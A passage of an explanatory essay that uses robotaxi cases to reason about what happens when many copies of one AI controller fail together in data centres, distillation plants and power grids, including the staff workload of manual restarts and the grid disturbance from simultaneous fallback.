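The documented cases involve robotaxis, so we can only infer lessons for power grids, industrial plants and data centres. Copies of one controller would have the same weaknesses there too, and a heatwave could push the cooling systems of many data centres towards the same limit on the same afternoon. A power cut could also disable the data links that a remote team needs.

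If conventional rules can take over when controllers stop, as in the commercial cooling trials, no building has to wait for a person. But switching the AI back on by hand, which is easy at two sites, could take days at 500. The distillation column at Yokkaichi had no such fallback. If a single event stopped the controllers of 20 such columns run from one control room, and each column needed a manual adjustment every 15 minutes, staff would have to make an adjustment every 45 seconds. An attention budget for one controller's alarms would be misleading there, because all 20 controllers would need the same staff.

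Machines waiting in a plant don't block each other as cars do, but if many controllers on a grid switch to a backup at the same time, the switch itself could cause a disturbance. If 200 battery sites were each supplying 5 megawatts and all went to a neutral state together, the grid would lose 1,000 megawatts at once. Engineers could stagger the switches or have each site hold its last safe output for a while, but some controllers would then stay in charge longer after reaching their limits.
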